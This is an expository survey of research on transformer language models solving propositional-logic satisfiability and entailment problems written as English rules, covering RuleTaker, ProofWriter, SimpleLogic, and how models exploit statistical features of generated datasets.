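# How transformer language models handle propositional logic written as English if-then rules, and where they fail as problems grow

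## What is the model asked to do?

Propositional logic is the study of what follows from statements joined by words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if", where each statement is treated as a unit that is either true or false. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. Since 2020, researchers have tested transformers on propositional logic by writing a set of if-then rules in English and asking the model either whether all the rules can hold at once or whether some conclusion follows from them.

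The tests are deliberately artificial. Knowledge of the world doesn't help with them, and an ordinary computer program can work out the right answer to every problem. Experimenters can make a problem larger by adding statements and rules. Models tend to do well on small problems and worse on large ones. Researchers disagree about whether the good scores come from logical inference or from superficial patterns in the problems.

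### From English rules to clauses

The rules below come from Richardson and Sabharwal (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, who built one of the harder tests of this kind:

1. If carrot and not steak then apples.
2. If apples and grapes then no carrots.
3. If no carrots and no steak then no apples.

Richardson and Sabharwal left verbs out of the sentences because some of the models they tested accept only short texts. This doesn't change the logic. They suggest reading the rules as parts of a recipe, such as "if you have carrots and no steak, you need apples."

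The four variables here are carrots, steak, apples and grapes. A variable is a basic statement that is either true or false, such as "there are carrots". A literal is a variable or its negation, so "carrots" and "no carrots" are both literals. A clause is a list of literals joined by "or", and it is true when at least one of them is true.

Every rule of this form is equivalent to a clause. Rule 1, "If carrot and not steak then apples", fails only when there are carrots, no steak and no apples. It holds whenever there are no carrots, or there is steak, or there are apples, so it is true in exactly the same situations as the clause "no carrot, or steak, or apples". Negating each condition, keeping the conclusion and joining them all with "or" turns any such rule into a clause.

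| Rule | Clause | Broken only by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If carrot and not steak then apples | no carrots, or steak, or apples | carrots, no steak, no apples |
| 2. If apples and grapes then no carrots | no apples, or no grapes, or no carrots | apples, grapes, carrots |
| 3. If no carrots and no steak then no apples | carrots, or steak, or no apples | no carrots, no steak, apples |

A clause has no direction, although the English rule seems to have one. "If carrot and no apples then steak" turns into the same clause as rule 1, and so does "If no steak and no apples then no carrots". A reader who knows there are carrots but no apples can therefore use rule 1 to conclude that there is steak. Richardson and Sabharwal's program drew random clauses and put each one into an English sentence template.

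### Satisfiability and entailment

An assignment makes each variable true or false. A rule set is satisfiable when some assignment makes every rule hold. Rules 1 to 3 are satisfiable because they all hold when carrots and apples are true and steak and grapes are false. Rule 1 holds because there are apples, rule 2 because there are no grapes, and rule 3 because there are carrots. An assignment that proves a rule set satisfiable is called a witness, and anyone can check it rule by rule. Four variables have 2⁴ = 16 possible assignments. Each of the three rules excludes two of them, with no overlap, so ten assignments satisfy the whole set.

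Adding the facts "carrots", "no steak" and "grapes" to the three rules makes the set unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of true and false can satisfy all six statements. Carrots without steak meet both conditions of rule 1, so there must be apples. Apples and grapes meet both conditions of rule 2, so there must be no carrots, which contradicts the first fact.

Without "grapes", the contradiction disappears. "Carrots" and "no steak" still force apples, and rule 2 can then hold only if there are no grapes. The rules together with "carrots" and "no steak" therefore entail "no grapes", meaning that "no grapes" is true in every assignment that makes all the premises true. The contradiction in the previous paragraph established this by showing that no assignment makes both the premises and "grapes" true. In general, we can test whether a conclusion follows by adding its negation to the premises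 and checking whether the result is unsatisfiable.

Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Language Satisfiability*, start from this equivalence and note that it works in both directions, so someone who can only check entailment can still decide satisfiability. To do so, they set one statement aside, here "grapes", and check whether the other statements entail its negation. The full set is unsatisfiable exactly when those statements do.

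When a conclusion does not follow, its negation need not follow either. Suppose "carrots" is the only fact. Then "grapes" does not follow, because the earlier witness has none, and "no grapes" does not follow either, because having carrots, steak and grapes but no apples also satisfies all three rules. Showing that neither conclusion follows takes two satisfiability checks, one with "grapes" added to the premises and one with "no grapes" added.

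### The two tasks, and a harder variant

Richardson and Sabharwal used the satisfiability task: the model reads a rule set and must label it satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, had earlier used the conclusion task. Their model reads some facts and rules, then a statement, and must answer true or false. One of their problems includes the facts "Bob is big" and "Bob is round" and four rules, which amount to this:

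- Anyone big is rough.
- Anyone both young and round is kind.
- Anyone both round and big is blue.
- Anyone rough is green.

"Bob is green" is true because Bob is big, which makes him rough, which in turn makes him green. "Bob is kind" is false because no fact or rule makes Bob young, so nothing proves that he is kind, and Clark and colleagues count anything the facts and rules don't prove as false. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption. Under the ordinary definition of entailment, whether Bob is kind would remain an open question, like the one about the grapes above. A later version of the test, which Richardson and Sabharwal used for comparison, drops the assumption and allows the answers yes, no and unknown.

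A stricter form of the satisfiability task requires the model to produce a satisfying assignment if there is one. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) separates this search problem from the decision problem, where the model only answers yes or no. A model can answer "satisfiable" correctly for a bad reason, but when there are many rules it is much less likely to produce a correct assignment by accident, and a checker can test the assignment against each rule. There is no equally simple check for an answer of "unsatisfiable".

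### Forward chaining, unit propagation and guessing

Bob's problem is easier than the food problem because it uses only definite rules, which have only positive conditions and a single positive conclusion. Forward chaining solves such problems by applying the rules to the known facts repeatedly until nothing new follows. The first pass through Bob's rules yields "rough" and "blue", the second yields "green", and the third yields nothing new, so the procedure stops. Deriving "green" took two successive rule applications, so its reasoning depth is two. "Kind" was never derived, so it is not provable.

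The method is fast because each pass either adds a statement or ends the process, and it never withdraws anything. With n variables, at most n passes can add something. Definite rules together with positive facts are always satisfiable, since making every variable true satisfies them all, so only the conclusion task is of interest for them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, restricted their tests to definite rules for simplicity, because reasoning with unrestricted propositional rules is far harder in the worst case.

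Rules 1 to 3 contain negations, so they are not definite. Unit propagation extends forward chaining to clauses of any kind. It starts from the facts, which are clauses with a single literal. It drops any clause that contains a known literal, because that clause already holds. It then removes every literal that contradicts a known one from the remaining clauses. When a clause has only one literal left, that literal becomes a new fact.

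Given the facts "carrots" and "no steak", the procedure removes "no carrots" and "steak" from the first clause, leaving "apples". The third clause contains "carrots", so it is already true and can be dropped. Removing "no apples" and "no carrots" from the second clause leaves "no grapes". The time this takes grows in proportion to the length of the rule set. Richardson and Sabharwal point out that unit propagation is enough for problems like Bob's, and that many solvers use it only as a preparatory step.

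The problem gets harder when propagation stalls, because the next step is then a guess. For example, if the only facts are "no steak" and "grapes", no rule applies, since rule 1 lacks "carrots", rule 2 lacks "apples", and rule 3 lacks "no carrots". If we guess that there are carrots, rule 1 yields apples, and rule 2 then uses apples and grapes to yield no carrots, which contradicts the guess. If we instead assume there are no carrots, rule 3 yields no apples, and there is no contradiction. The rules and the two facts therefore entail "no carrots", although applying the rules forward from the facts alone cannot derive it.

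Going back to change a guess is called backtracking. SAT solvers, the programs that decide satisfiability, combine it with unit propagation. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) describes how modern solvers alternate between choosing a value, propagating its consequences and analysing any conflict. The solver derives a new clause from each conflict, which keeps it from making the same mistake elsewhere in the search. One guess may be enough for a small problem, but a hard one requires guesses within other guesses, and the number of combinations can double with every variable added.

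### 2-SAT, 3-SAT and what NP-complete means

How much guessing a problem may need depends heavily on the length of its clauses. In 2-SAT every clause has two literals, in 3-SAT three. The food rules on their own are a 3-SAT problem, but the facts "no steak" and "grapes" reduce them to 2-SAT, because each clause loses one literal:

- no carrots, or apples
- no apples, or no carrots
- carrots, or no apples

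If one literal in a two-literal clause is false, the other must be true, so the clauses give implications that can be joined into chains. Here "carrots" implies "apples", and "apples" implies "no carrots". A chain starting from "no carrots" reaches "no apples" but never "carrots". A 2-SAT problem is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, one chain leads from the variable to its negation and another leads back. A program can check for such loops in time proportional to the size of the problem, without trying combinations of values.

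With three literals the chain breaks, because if one literal is false, the choice between the other two remains, and a solver may have to try both. 3-SAT is NP-complete. This means that a satisfiable problem has a witness that one can check quickly, as with the carrots and apples above, and that one can translate every other problem with quickly checkable solutions into 3-SAT with modest work. A fast method for 3-SAT would therefore give a fast method for all of these problems, which include many scheduling and packing problems. "Fast" here means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

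No polynomial-time method for 3-SAT is known, and the conjecture that none exists is called P ≠ NP. In November 2026, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue of the conjecture, which complexity theorists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for it. P ≠ NP itself is still open.

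An NP-complete problem does not necessarily take exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption, held that the worst-case work for 3-SAT multiplies by some fixed factor with every variable added. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. That running time could still grow faster than any polynomial.

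NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Solvers handle many large 3-SAT problems easily, and random ones are hard mainly when the ratio of rules to variables falls within a narrow range. The problems used to test transformers are tiny by comparison. Richardson and Sabharwal's main food-rule set stops at 12 variables, and a computer can try all 4,096 possible assignments almost instantly. The NP-completeness of 3-SAT therefore does little to explain why a model fails on a problem of that size.

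### Training a classifier or prompting a general model

Transformers read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model can handle only a limited number of tokens per problem. Researchers have given transformers rule sets in two ways.

In fine-tuning, researchers take a model that has already learned from ordinary text and train it further on many rule problems with the correct answers attached. Clark and colleagues did this with a model called RoBERTa, using 70% of each 100,000-example dataset for training. The fine-tuned model turns each problem into a single number, and a number above zero counts as "true". Richardson and Sabharwal trained a larger model, T5, to output the label for satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Conventional programs generate the correct answers, so the supply of training examples is practically unlimited. Such a classifier outputs no intermediate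 steps, so it has to do all its inference within the network's fixed number of layers.

In prompting, the researcher describes the task in words to a general-purpose model, without training it further, and reads its reply. Madusanka and colleagues asked several models to reply with "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". GPT-4 usually kept to those words, but Llama 2 often wrote something else. After the researchers added a worked example and asked for "True" or "False" instead, Llama 2 followed the format but did no better than guessing. A low score from a prompted model can therefore reflect trouble with the instructions as well as the logic, and separating the two requires a change of prompt like this one.

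Researchers can also ask the model to write out its reasoning. Hazra and colleagues turned each clause into a diner with likes and dislikes and told the model to think step by step. Rule 1 would become a person who likes steak and apples and dislikes carrots. That person is content if the order includes steak or apples, or leaves out carrots, and the model must find an order that suits every diner. Zhang, Chen and Chen gave their models bare formulas and asked for a step-by-step solution, along with the verdict, the number of guesses and backtracks, and a value for every variable if the formula was satisfiable. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek R1, are trained to write long intermediate reasoning before they answer. A model can use the written text to record a provisional assignment, note a conflict and return to an earlier guess.

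Fine-tuning a classifier shows what a network can learn from examples of the task, and the classifier's score depends on how closely the test problems resemble the training problems. Prompting measures what a general model can already do, though outsiders seldom know what was in the model's training data.

Most of these experiments report accuracy, the share of problems answered correctly, and many use balanced sets in which half the correct answers are yes and half are no. The chance level on such a set is 50%, which is the average score of any model that ignores the problem, even one that always gives the same answer. If the model answers "satisfiable" with probability p, it is right on a fraction p of the satisfiable half and 1 − p of the unsatisfiable half, so its average accuracy is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. If 90% of the problems were satisfiable, a model that always answered "satisfiable"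 would score 90%.

Small departures from 50% mean little. Madusanka and colleagues prompted their models with 1,200 problems for each type of language, and random guessing on that many problems usually scores between about 47% and 53%. The 50% figure also doesn't carry over to other formats. On the version of Bob's test with three answers, always choosing the most common one scored 43%. In the search problem, a random assignment satisfies rules 1 to 3 ten times out of sixteen, but each further random three-literal clause reduces the chance of success by an eighth on average. With forty clauses, a random assignment succeeds about once in two hundred tries.

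## Can a trained transformer draw conclusions from English rules?

In 2020, Clark and colleagues trained the transformer RoBERTa on 70,000 questions like the ones about Bob, and it then answered about 99% of new questions correctly. They called the trained models RuleTakers, and researchers now also call the dataset RuleTaker. Many later tests reuse these problems or were designed in response to them.

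### How the problems are made

A program randomly draws up to 16 facts and up to 9 rules. Half of the questions concern people and their attributes, as in "Alan is blue". The other half concern animals and include relations between them, as in "The cat chases the dog". In half of each group, the facts and rules may also contain "not".

The program then applies forward chaining until it has found every conclusion, and records the reasoning depth of each. At each depth, it turns one conclusion into a question whose answer is "true" and negates a conclusion of the same depth to make a question whose answer is "false". It also asks about statements that the rules do not prove, which count as false. It adds "not" to half of these, which makes their answer "true", so the word "not" in a question is little help in guessing the answer.

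Sentence templates turn the facts, rules and questions into English. Clark and colleagues made five datasets, with maximum reasoning depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. At depth 0, the text already contains the statement, so the model only has to look it up. No rule set appears in both the training and test parts of a dataset.

### Two readings of "not"

One of the animal problems includes the fact that the rabbit eats the bald eagle, along with two rules that amount to this:

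- Anyone who eats the bald eagle and does not eat the rabbit is furry.
- Anyone furry likes the cat.

The model must say whether the rabbit likes the cat. The answer is "true", by the following chain:

1. The rabbit eats the bald eagle, as the text states.
2. Nothing in the text proves that the rabbit eats the rabbit, so "does not eat the rabbit" counts as true.
3. Both conditions of the first rule hold, so the rabbit is furry.
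4. By the second rule, the rabbit likes the cat.

Step 2 applies the closed-world assumption inside a rule. Logicians call this negation as failure, because "not" holds whenever the attempt to prove the positive statement fails. Adding a fact can invalidate a conclusion reached this way, which never happens in ordinary logic. For example, if we add the fact that the rabbit eats the rabbit, the proof that it is furry no longer works. Negation as failure can also be circular. If Bob is red when he is not blue, and blue when he is not red, the rules support two different answers. Clark and colleagues meant to discard all such rule sets.

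They also point out that this reading can clash with common sense. Given only the rule that a car without gas does not work, their model concludes that the car does not work, because it cannot prove that the car has gas.

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) introduced the later version that also allows the answer "unknown". In this open-world version, a negative statement needs its own proof. No fact or rule establishes that the rabbit does not eat the rabbit, so the first rule does not apply and the answer about the rabbit changes to "unknown". Tafjord and colleagues also regenerated the closed-world problems, partly because a bug had let a few circular rule sets through.

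### Questions deeper than those in training

Clark and colleagues trained one copy of RoBERTa on each of the five datasets. Every copy scored at least 99.2% on new problems from its own dataset. The researchers then gave all five copies the test questions from the deepest dataset. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Depth of question | Trained to depth 0 | Trained to depth 1 | Trained to depth 2 | Trained to depth 3 | Trained to depth 5 |
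|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |

The model trained only on lookup questions does far worse than chance on deep questions. It had learned to label every fact false unless the text stated it, but most deep questions are about facts that the rules prove.

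The model trained to depth 3 lost almost no accuracy at depths 4 and 5, which is the basis for the paper's headline claim of 95% or more on questions deeper than those in training. But the model trained to depth 2 scored only 37.2% at depth 5. Clark and colleagues observe that deeper training generalises better, but they don't explain why one extra level matters so much. The depth-3 model also extrapolated only two levels beyond its training data.

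RoBERTa's earlier training on ordinary text seems to have helped. When Clark and colleagues systematically replaced every word in the depth-3 dataset with a random one, which destroyed the grammar but kept the logic, accuracy dropped from 99.3% to 83.3%.

They also tested whether the model's answers depended on the right sentences. They took provable statements from problems without negation and deleted one sentence of the text at a time. When the deleted sentence was irrelevant, the model kept its answer more than 99% of the time. When every proof needed the deleted sentence, the answer should have changed from "true" to "false", but the model changed it in only 81% of cases and wrongly kept answering "true" in the rest. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by formal rules, would have changed its answer every time. In *RobustLR*, Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022) later found that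 models trained on deductive datasets responded inconsistently to small logical edits and that negation was especially hard for them to learn.

### Hand-written and reworded rules

Clark and colleagues next tried the models, without further training, on six rule sets that people had written. Two are versions of a well-known logic puzzle about which birds can fly. The other four describe electrical circuits, using between 5 and 12 rules, with questions such as whether the light bulb is glowing. The model trained to depth 5 scored 97.5% and 100% on the bird puzzles, and 96.9%, 98.3%, 91.8% and 76.7% on the circuits.

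The model scored over 90% on five of the six sets, but the sixth contains 4,224 of the 5,270 questions. *PRover* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) reports that the model scored 80.1% on all the questions together. On the sixth set, it scored lower than the lookup model, which got 91.9%. Most of the questions in that set evidently concern statements that the rules do not prove, so a model can do well by treating anything unstated as false. Clark and colleagues traced the errors to a type of unprovable statement that was very rare in the training data, and they warn that a trained model can have such blind spots.

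To test models on more natural English, Clark and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rewrite the facts and rules. For example, "Bob is cold" became "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold." The best model trained only on template sentences scored 66.6% overall and 25.4% on questions of depth 4. When they added reworded problems to the depth-3 training data, the score on wordings new to the model rose to 98.8% overall and 90.1% at depth 4.

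### Proofs written at once or one inference at a time

Saha and colleagues trained a model, also based on RoBERTa, to give both an answer and a proof, which took the form of a diagram linking the facts and rules used. On questions of depth 5, it answered 99.3% correctly, but only 65.1% of its proofs were exactly right. The errors were typically small, as the model found on average six of the seven links in a proof of that depth.

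ProofWriter uses the version of T5, a text-generating transformer, with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Tafjord and colleagues compared two ways of using it. In the all-at-once version, the model takes the rules and the question as input and generates the answer and the full proof. The step-by-step version uses a method called forward chaining. The model takes only the facts and rules as input and generates a single conclusion that follows by one rule application. An ordinary program adds this conclusion to the text and runs the model again, until the model outputs that nothing new follows. The program then looks for the question, or its negation, among the conclusions.

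The all-at-once version got 97.2% of closed-world proofs right after training on questions up to depth 5, slightly more than the step-by-step version's 95.4%. The step-by-step version did better when the all-at-once version had trained only on questions up to depth 3. The table gives the closed-world results for that comparison, in per cent.

| Depth of question | Answers, all at once | Answers, step by step | Proofs, all at once | Proofs, step by step |
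|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 99.7 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 98.9 | 27.4 | 87.8 |

The open-world results are similar for proofs. At depth 5, the all-at-once version got 35.1% right and the step-by-step version got 86.4%. Its answers were more accurate than its proofs, at 93.7%. The comparison slightly favours the step-by-step version, because its training covered all of a rule set's conclusions, and rule sets in the depth-3 dataset can have conclusions as deep as seven steps. Still, each training example covered only one step, and the gap is large.

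The all-at-once results also show that a model can often answer correctly while giving a wrong proof. After training to depth 3, a smaller T5 with 770 million parameters answered 92.3% of the closed-world questions at depth 5 correctly, but only 12.4% of its proofs were right. High accuracy on deep questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has followed the chain of rules.

The step-by-step version also transferred better to the hand-written rules, with 97.0% of answers correct against 85.5% for the all-at-once version. Its proofs consist of inferences that the model actually made, while an all-at-once proof may be an explanation written after the fact. However, the step-by-step method is wasteful because it derives everything that follows from the rules, whether or not the question needs it. Each conclusion also lengthens the text, which can then exceed T5's default limit of 512 tokens.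 Because the program repeats the steps, the good results at depth 5 are evidence that the network makes single inferences reliably, but not that it can carry out five inferences internally.

### Training for much greater depth

Later work has taken inference without written steps much further. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) gave models a starting fact, a goal and many single-condition rules, such as "If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", but with invented nouns. The model had to name the next step of the proof without writing anything else first. When several rules apply, sometimes only one leads to the goal. They measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a systematic search must explore to tell the right choice from the wrong ones.

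Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, reached about 45% accuracy when it trained from the start on problems with lookahead up to 256. Huang and colleagues then started training with a maximum lookahead of 8 and raised it by 8 whenever the model reached 98% accuracy on its recent training examples. With this staged training, the same model scored 98% on new problems across the full range up to 256. Progress slowed as the problems got deeper, and the best-fitting curve levels off at a lookahead of about 324 for this model.

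These test problems were no deeper than the training problems, so the experiment shows that suitable training can teach a network to follow very long chains, but does not show that it can handle depths it has never seen. The skill carried over only partly to other tests. A larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 54.9% on open-world ProofWriter questions after staged training up to lookahead 48, compared with 40.6% after the same amount of training without stages.

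### Long chains of easy steps

Clark and colleagues concluded that transformers can act as limited "soft theorem provers" over rules written in English. "Soft" means that they tolerate loose wording. In one reworded problem, Charlie has green teeth, and the model should treat him as green, which strict logic would not allow. The claim is only about how well the model's answers match those of a formal reasoner. They explicitly left open whether the model is "reasoning", and what that would mean for a neural network.

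Their measure of difficulty was depth, and most of the steps it counts are necessary. In principle, a question labelled depth 5 could have a shortcut that skips some of the five steps. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, looked for such shortcuts in ProofWriter's problems and found few. On average, 93% of the steps in the smallest proof occur in every possible proof. However, between 85% and 90% of the facts are irrelevant, and the problems are repetitive, with the questions at depth 5 requiring only 42 different combinations of rule types.

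Greater depth also did not make the individual steps harder to find. A RuleTaker problem of depth 5 takes more rounds of forward chaining than one of depth 1, but it seldom requires a guess. When Richardson and Sabharwal ran a standard solver on these problems, it made a median of zero guesses and almost never had to backtrack. High scores at depth 5 therefore show that a model can handle a longer chain, but not how it performs when the rules allow several possibilities and it has to try them out.

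These results date from 2020 and 2021, and later tests changed their interpretation. Models trained on RuleTaker scored only 58% to 60% on harder problems that Richardson and Sabharwal built in the same style. Zhang and colleagues attributed near-perfect scores on a similar test to statistical features of the problems.

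## Did the trained models reason, or pick up patterns that go with the answer?

RoBERTa scored about 99% on RuleTaker problems that came from the same program as its training problems. A model could get that score by applying the rules or by learning patterns in the program's problems that go with the answer. Zhang and colleagues wrote two programs that generate the same kind of problem in different ways. They trained BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, on problems from one program and tested it on problems from both. It was nearly perfect on problems from the program it had trained on, but did little better than guessing on some of the other program's problems.

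### SimpleLogic and its two generators

Zhang and colleagues call their test SimpleLogic. Each problem states some facts about Alice, such as "Alice is frail", and some rules, such as "If frail, then helpless", and asks whether Alice has some other quality. All the rules are definite and have one to three conditions. A problem has between 5 and 30 variables, at least one fact, and at most four rules per variable. The variables are adjectives from a list of 150, and their ordinary meanings don't affect the answers. As in RuleTaker, anything the rules don't prove counts as false.

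Reasoning depth ranges from 0 to 6. For a statement with no proof, the depth is how far a search backward from the question must go before every possible proof has failed.

One of the problems has ten adjectives, 36 rules and a single fact, that Alice is frail. The question is whether she is disgusted. Forward chaining yields "helpless" and "broad-minded", then "impatient", then "long", and then stops. Three rules lead to "disgusted", but they require Alice to be blushing, frantic or fancy. Each of those qualities depends on another that Alice can't be shown to have, so the rules form a circle that can't be reached from the one given fact. The answer is "false", although a reader who noticed only how often "disgusted" appears might guess "true".

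In the 2023 talk *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*, Van den Broeck, one of the researchers, puts the number of possible SimpleLogic problems at about 10³⁶⁰. Sampling them uniformly would be useless for training, because more than 99.99% have exactly 30 variables and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other sampling methods.

- **Rules first (RP, for "rule-priority").** The program picks the numbers of variables, facts and rules at random, and then picks the facts, the rules and the question. Only then does it work out the answer, by forward chaining.
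- **Labels first (LP, for "label-priority").** The program starts by marking every variable true or false and sorting the variables into layers. Each variable above the first layer gets a rule whose conditions come from the layer below and carry the same mark. The program then adds random rules, but rejects any that would derive a false variable from true ones. The true variables in the first layer become the facts.

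Either method can in principle produce any problem in the space. Zhang and colleagues used each method to generate a set of 560,000 problems, with 80,000 at each of the seven depths.

### High scores that don't transfer

The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent at each reasoning depth.

| Depth | Trained on RP, tested on RP | Trained on RP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on RP | Trained on LP, tested on LP |
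|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 66.9 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 53.0 | 99.9 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 54.2 | 99.9 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 59.5 | 99.7 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 65.6 | 99.7 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 69.2 | 99.0 |

The LP-trained model does worst on RP problems at depth 2 and then improves as the problems get deeper, so difficulty with long chains can't be the only cause of its errors. A likely reason for the improvement is that the share of "false" answers in SimpleLogic grows with depth, which Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) noticed when they reused the data in *Reasoning in Transformers*. A model that tends to answer "false" would then score better on deeper problems without reasoning any better.

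Zhang and colleagues next trained BERT on a mixture of both sets, and it scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new problems from the mixture. They then created a third set, LP*, by slightly altering the LP program so that its problems tended to have more alternative proofs. The same model scored 80.3% on LP* at depth 3 and 55.2% at depth 6. T5 also failed to transfer from one set to another.

Enström and colleagues repeated the main experiment with the same settings and saw the same general pattern. Their RP-trained BERT scored 50.0% on LP problems of depth 6. Their LP-trained BERT scored 64.5% on RP problems of depth 2, but 92.5% at depth 1, compared with 66.9% in the original experiment. The failure on deeper problems therefore looks robust, but the failure at depth 1 seems to vary between training runs.

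### Why more rules mean more "true" answers

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical features, which are countable properties of a problem that correlate with the answer without determining it. The simplest is the number of rules. SimpleLogic's rules never contain "not", so an extra rule can make a new statement provable but can't undo an existing proof. If the facts and question stay the same, adding a rule can therefore change the answer from "false" to "true" but never the reverse. This doesn't hold for RuleTaker's rules with "not".

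Randomly generated problems with more rules more often have the answer "true". In the RP set, the answer is "true" for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A model could get 92.7% of the 80-rule problems right by counting the rules and ignoring their content.

Other features are less obvious. Zhang and colleagues define the branching factor of a problem as

(number of facts + total length of the rules) ÷ (number of facts + number of rules),

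where the length of a rule is the number of variables in it, including the conclusion. Two facts, a rule with one condition and a rule with three conditions give (2 + 2 + 4) ÷ (2 + 2) = 2. A rule with many conditions is harder to trigger, so in the RP set a higher branching factor goes with fewer "true" answers. Features can also be combined, and Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody could list them all.

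These correlations differ from one generator to another, so relying on them would hurt a model on a new set. Vompa and Tammet (2026) measured them in their own versions of the two sets in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*. The number of rules correlates with a "true" answer at 0.28 in RP and 0.42 in LP. The number of facts correlates at 0.12 in RP but −0.17 in LP, so treating many facts as a sign of "true" would help a model on RP and hurt it on LP.

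### Taking the features out of the data

To test whether BERT used the number of rules to predict the answer, Zhang and colleagues built a version of RP meant to have "true" as the answer to half the problems at each rule count. They also wanted to keep the dataset's size and its mix of small and large problems. Deleting surplus problems with the more common answer would have cut the 2,322 problems with 80 rules to 339, so they generated ten times as many problems as they needed and discarded most of them. This balanced the answers for problems with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the set.

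| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| RP | balanced RP | 96.7 | 93.5 | 88.3 |
| RP | LP | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| balanced RP | RP | 98.5 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| balanced RP | balanced RP | 97.8 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| balanced RP | LP | 93.1 | 81.3 | 68.1 |

At depth 6, the RP-trained model lost 7.2 points when the number of rules no longer helped predict the answer. Zhang and colleagues say that only reliance on this number can explain the loss. That may be a little too strong, because even the model trained on balanced data scored 2.6 points lower on the balanced test than on the ordinary one, so the balanced problems may be slightly harder. The LP results also support their explanation. Balanced training raised LP accuracy at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, although neither model had trained on LP problems. In the replication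 by Enström and colleagues, the gain was smaller, from 50.0% to 57.2%.

Removing several features at once takes much more computation. Suppose a share p of the problems in some group have the answer "true", and p is more than half. To fill half of a group of the same size with "false" problems, the program has to generate 1 ÷ (2(1 − p)) times as many problems. This multiple rises steeply as p approaches 1, and combining features pushes p towards 1.

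| Group of RP problems | Share with answer "true" | Data needed, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

These multiples are lower bounds for the whole dataset, because other combinations of values may be more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing many features together is computationally infeasible.

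Their calculation assumes that researchers generate problems at random and throw away the surplus. Vompa and Tammet edit problems instead. To make a provable LP problem unprovable, they usually delete a rule that the proof needs and add a decoy rule that concludes the statement being tested but can't be used to prove it. To make an unprovable problem provable, they add a rule that completes a proof and delete another that had the same conclusion. Each problem is then paired with a very similar one that has the opposite answer and almost the same counts.

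With the twins included, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer dropped to 0.02 in RP and below 0.01 in LP, and the correlations for most of the other nine measured features also dropped close to zero. One exception in RP was the number of rules that conclude the statement in question, whose correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.13. Vompa and Tammet warn that a network might still learn to recognise the edited problems and use the old cues on the rest. Editing problems is an easy way to weaken the known cues, but it can't guarantee that no others remain.

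### Short and long contradictions in English

Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, found a similar weakness in the satisfiability task. Their problems consist of sentences such as these:

- Every artist is a beekeeper.
- Every beekeeper is a carpenter.
- No carpenter is a dentist.
- Some artist is a dentist.

The model must say whether all the sentences can be true together, and in this example they can't. Words like "every" and "some" take the problems beyond propositional logic, but the first three sentences work like the chains of implications in 2-SAT.

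Schlegel and colleagues used five fragments of English, each allowing different kinds of sentence. For each fragment, they generated 60,000 training problems of 15 to 30 sentences and used a theorem prover to find the right answers. They trained three transformers, RoBERTa, XLNet and Electra, and averaged the results. On new random problems of the same length, accuracy ranged from 74% to 94% across the fragments, but it didn't follow their theoretical difficulty. The models scored 76% on one of the easiest fragments and 74% on the hardest, for which the worst case provably takes exponential time.

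In four of the fragments, accuracy held up fairly well on problems of more than 30 sentences. But these problems weren't harder than the shorter ones, because most of the added text was irrelevant. The prover needed an average of 3.58 sentences to show a contradiction in the longer problems, compared with 3.50 in the shorter ones.

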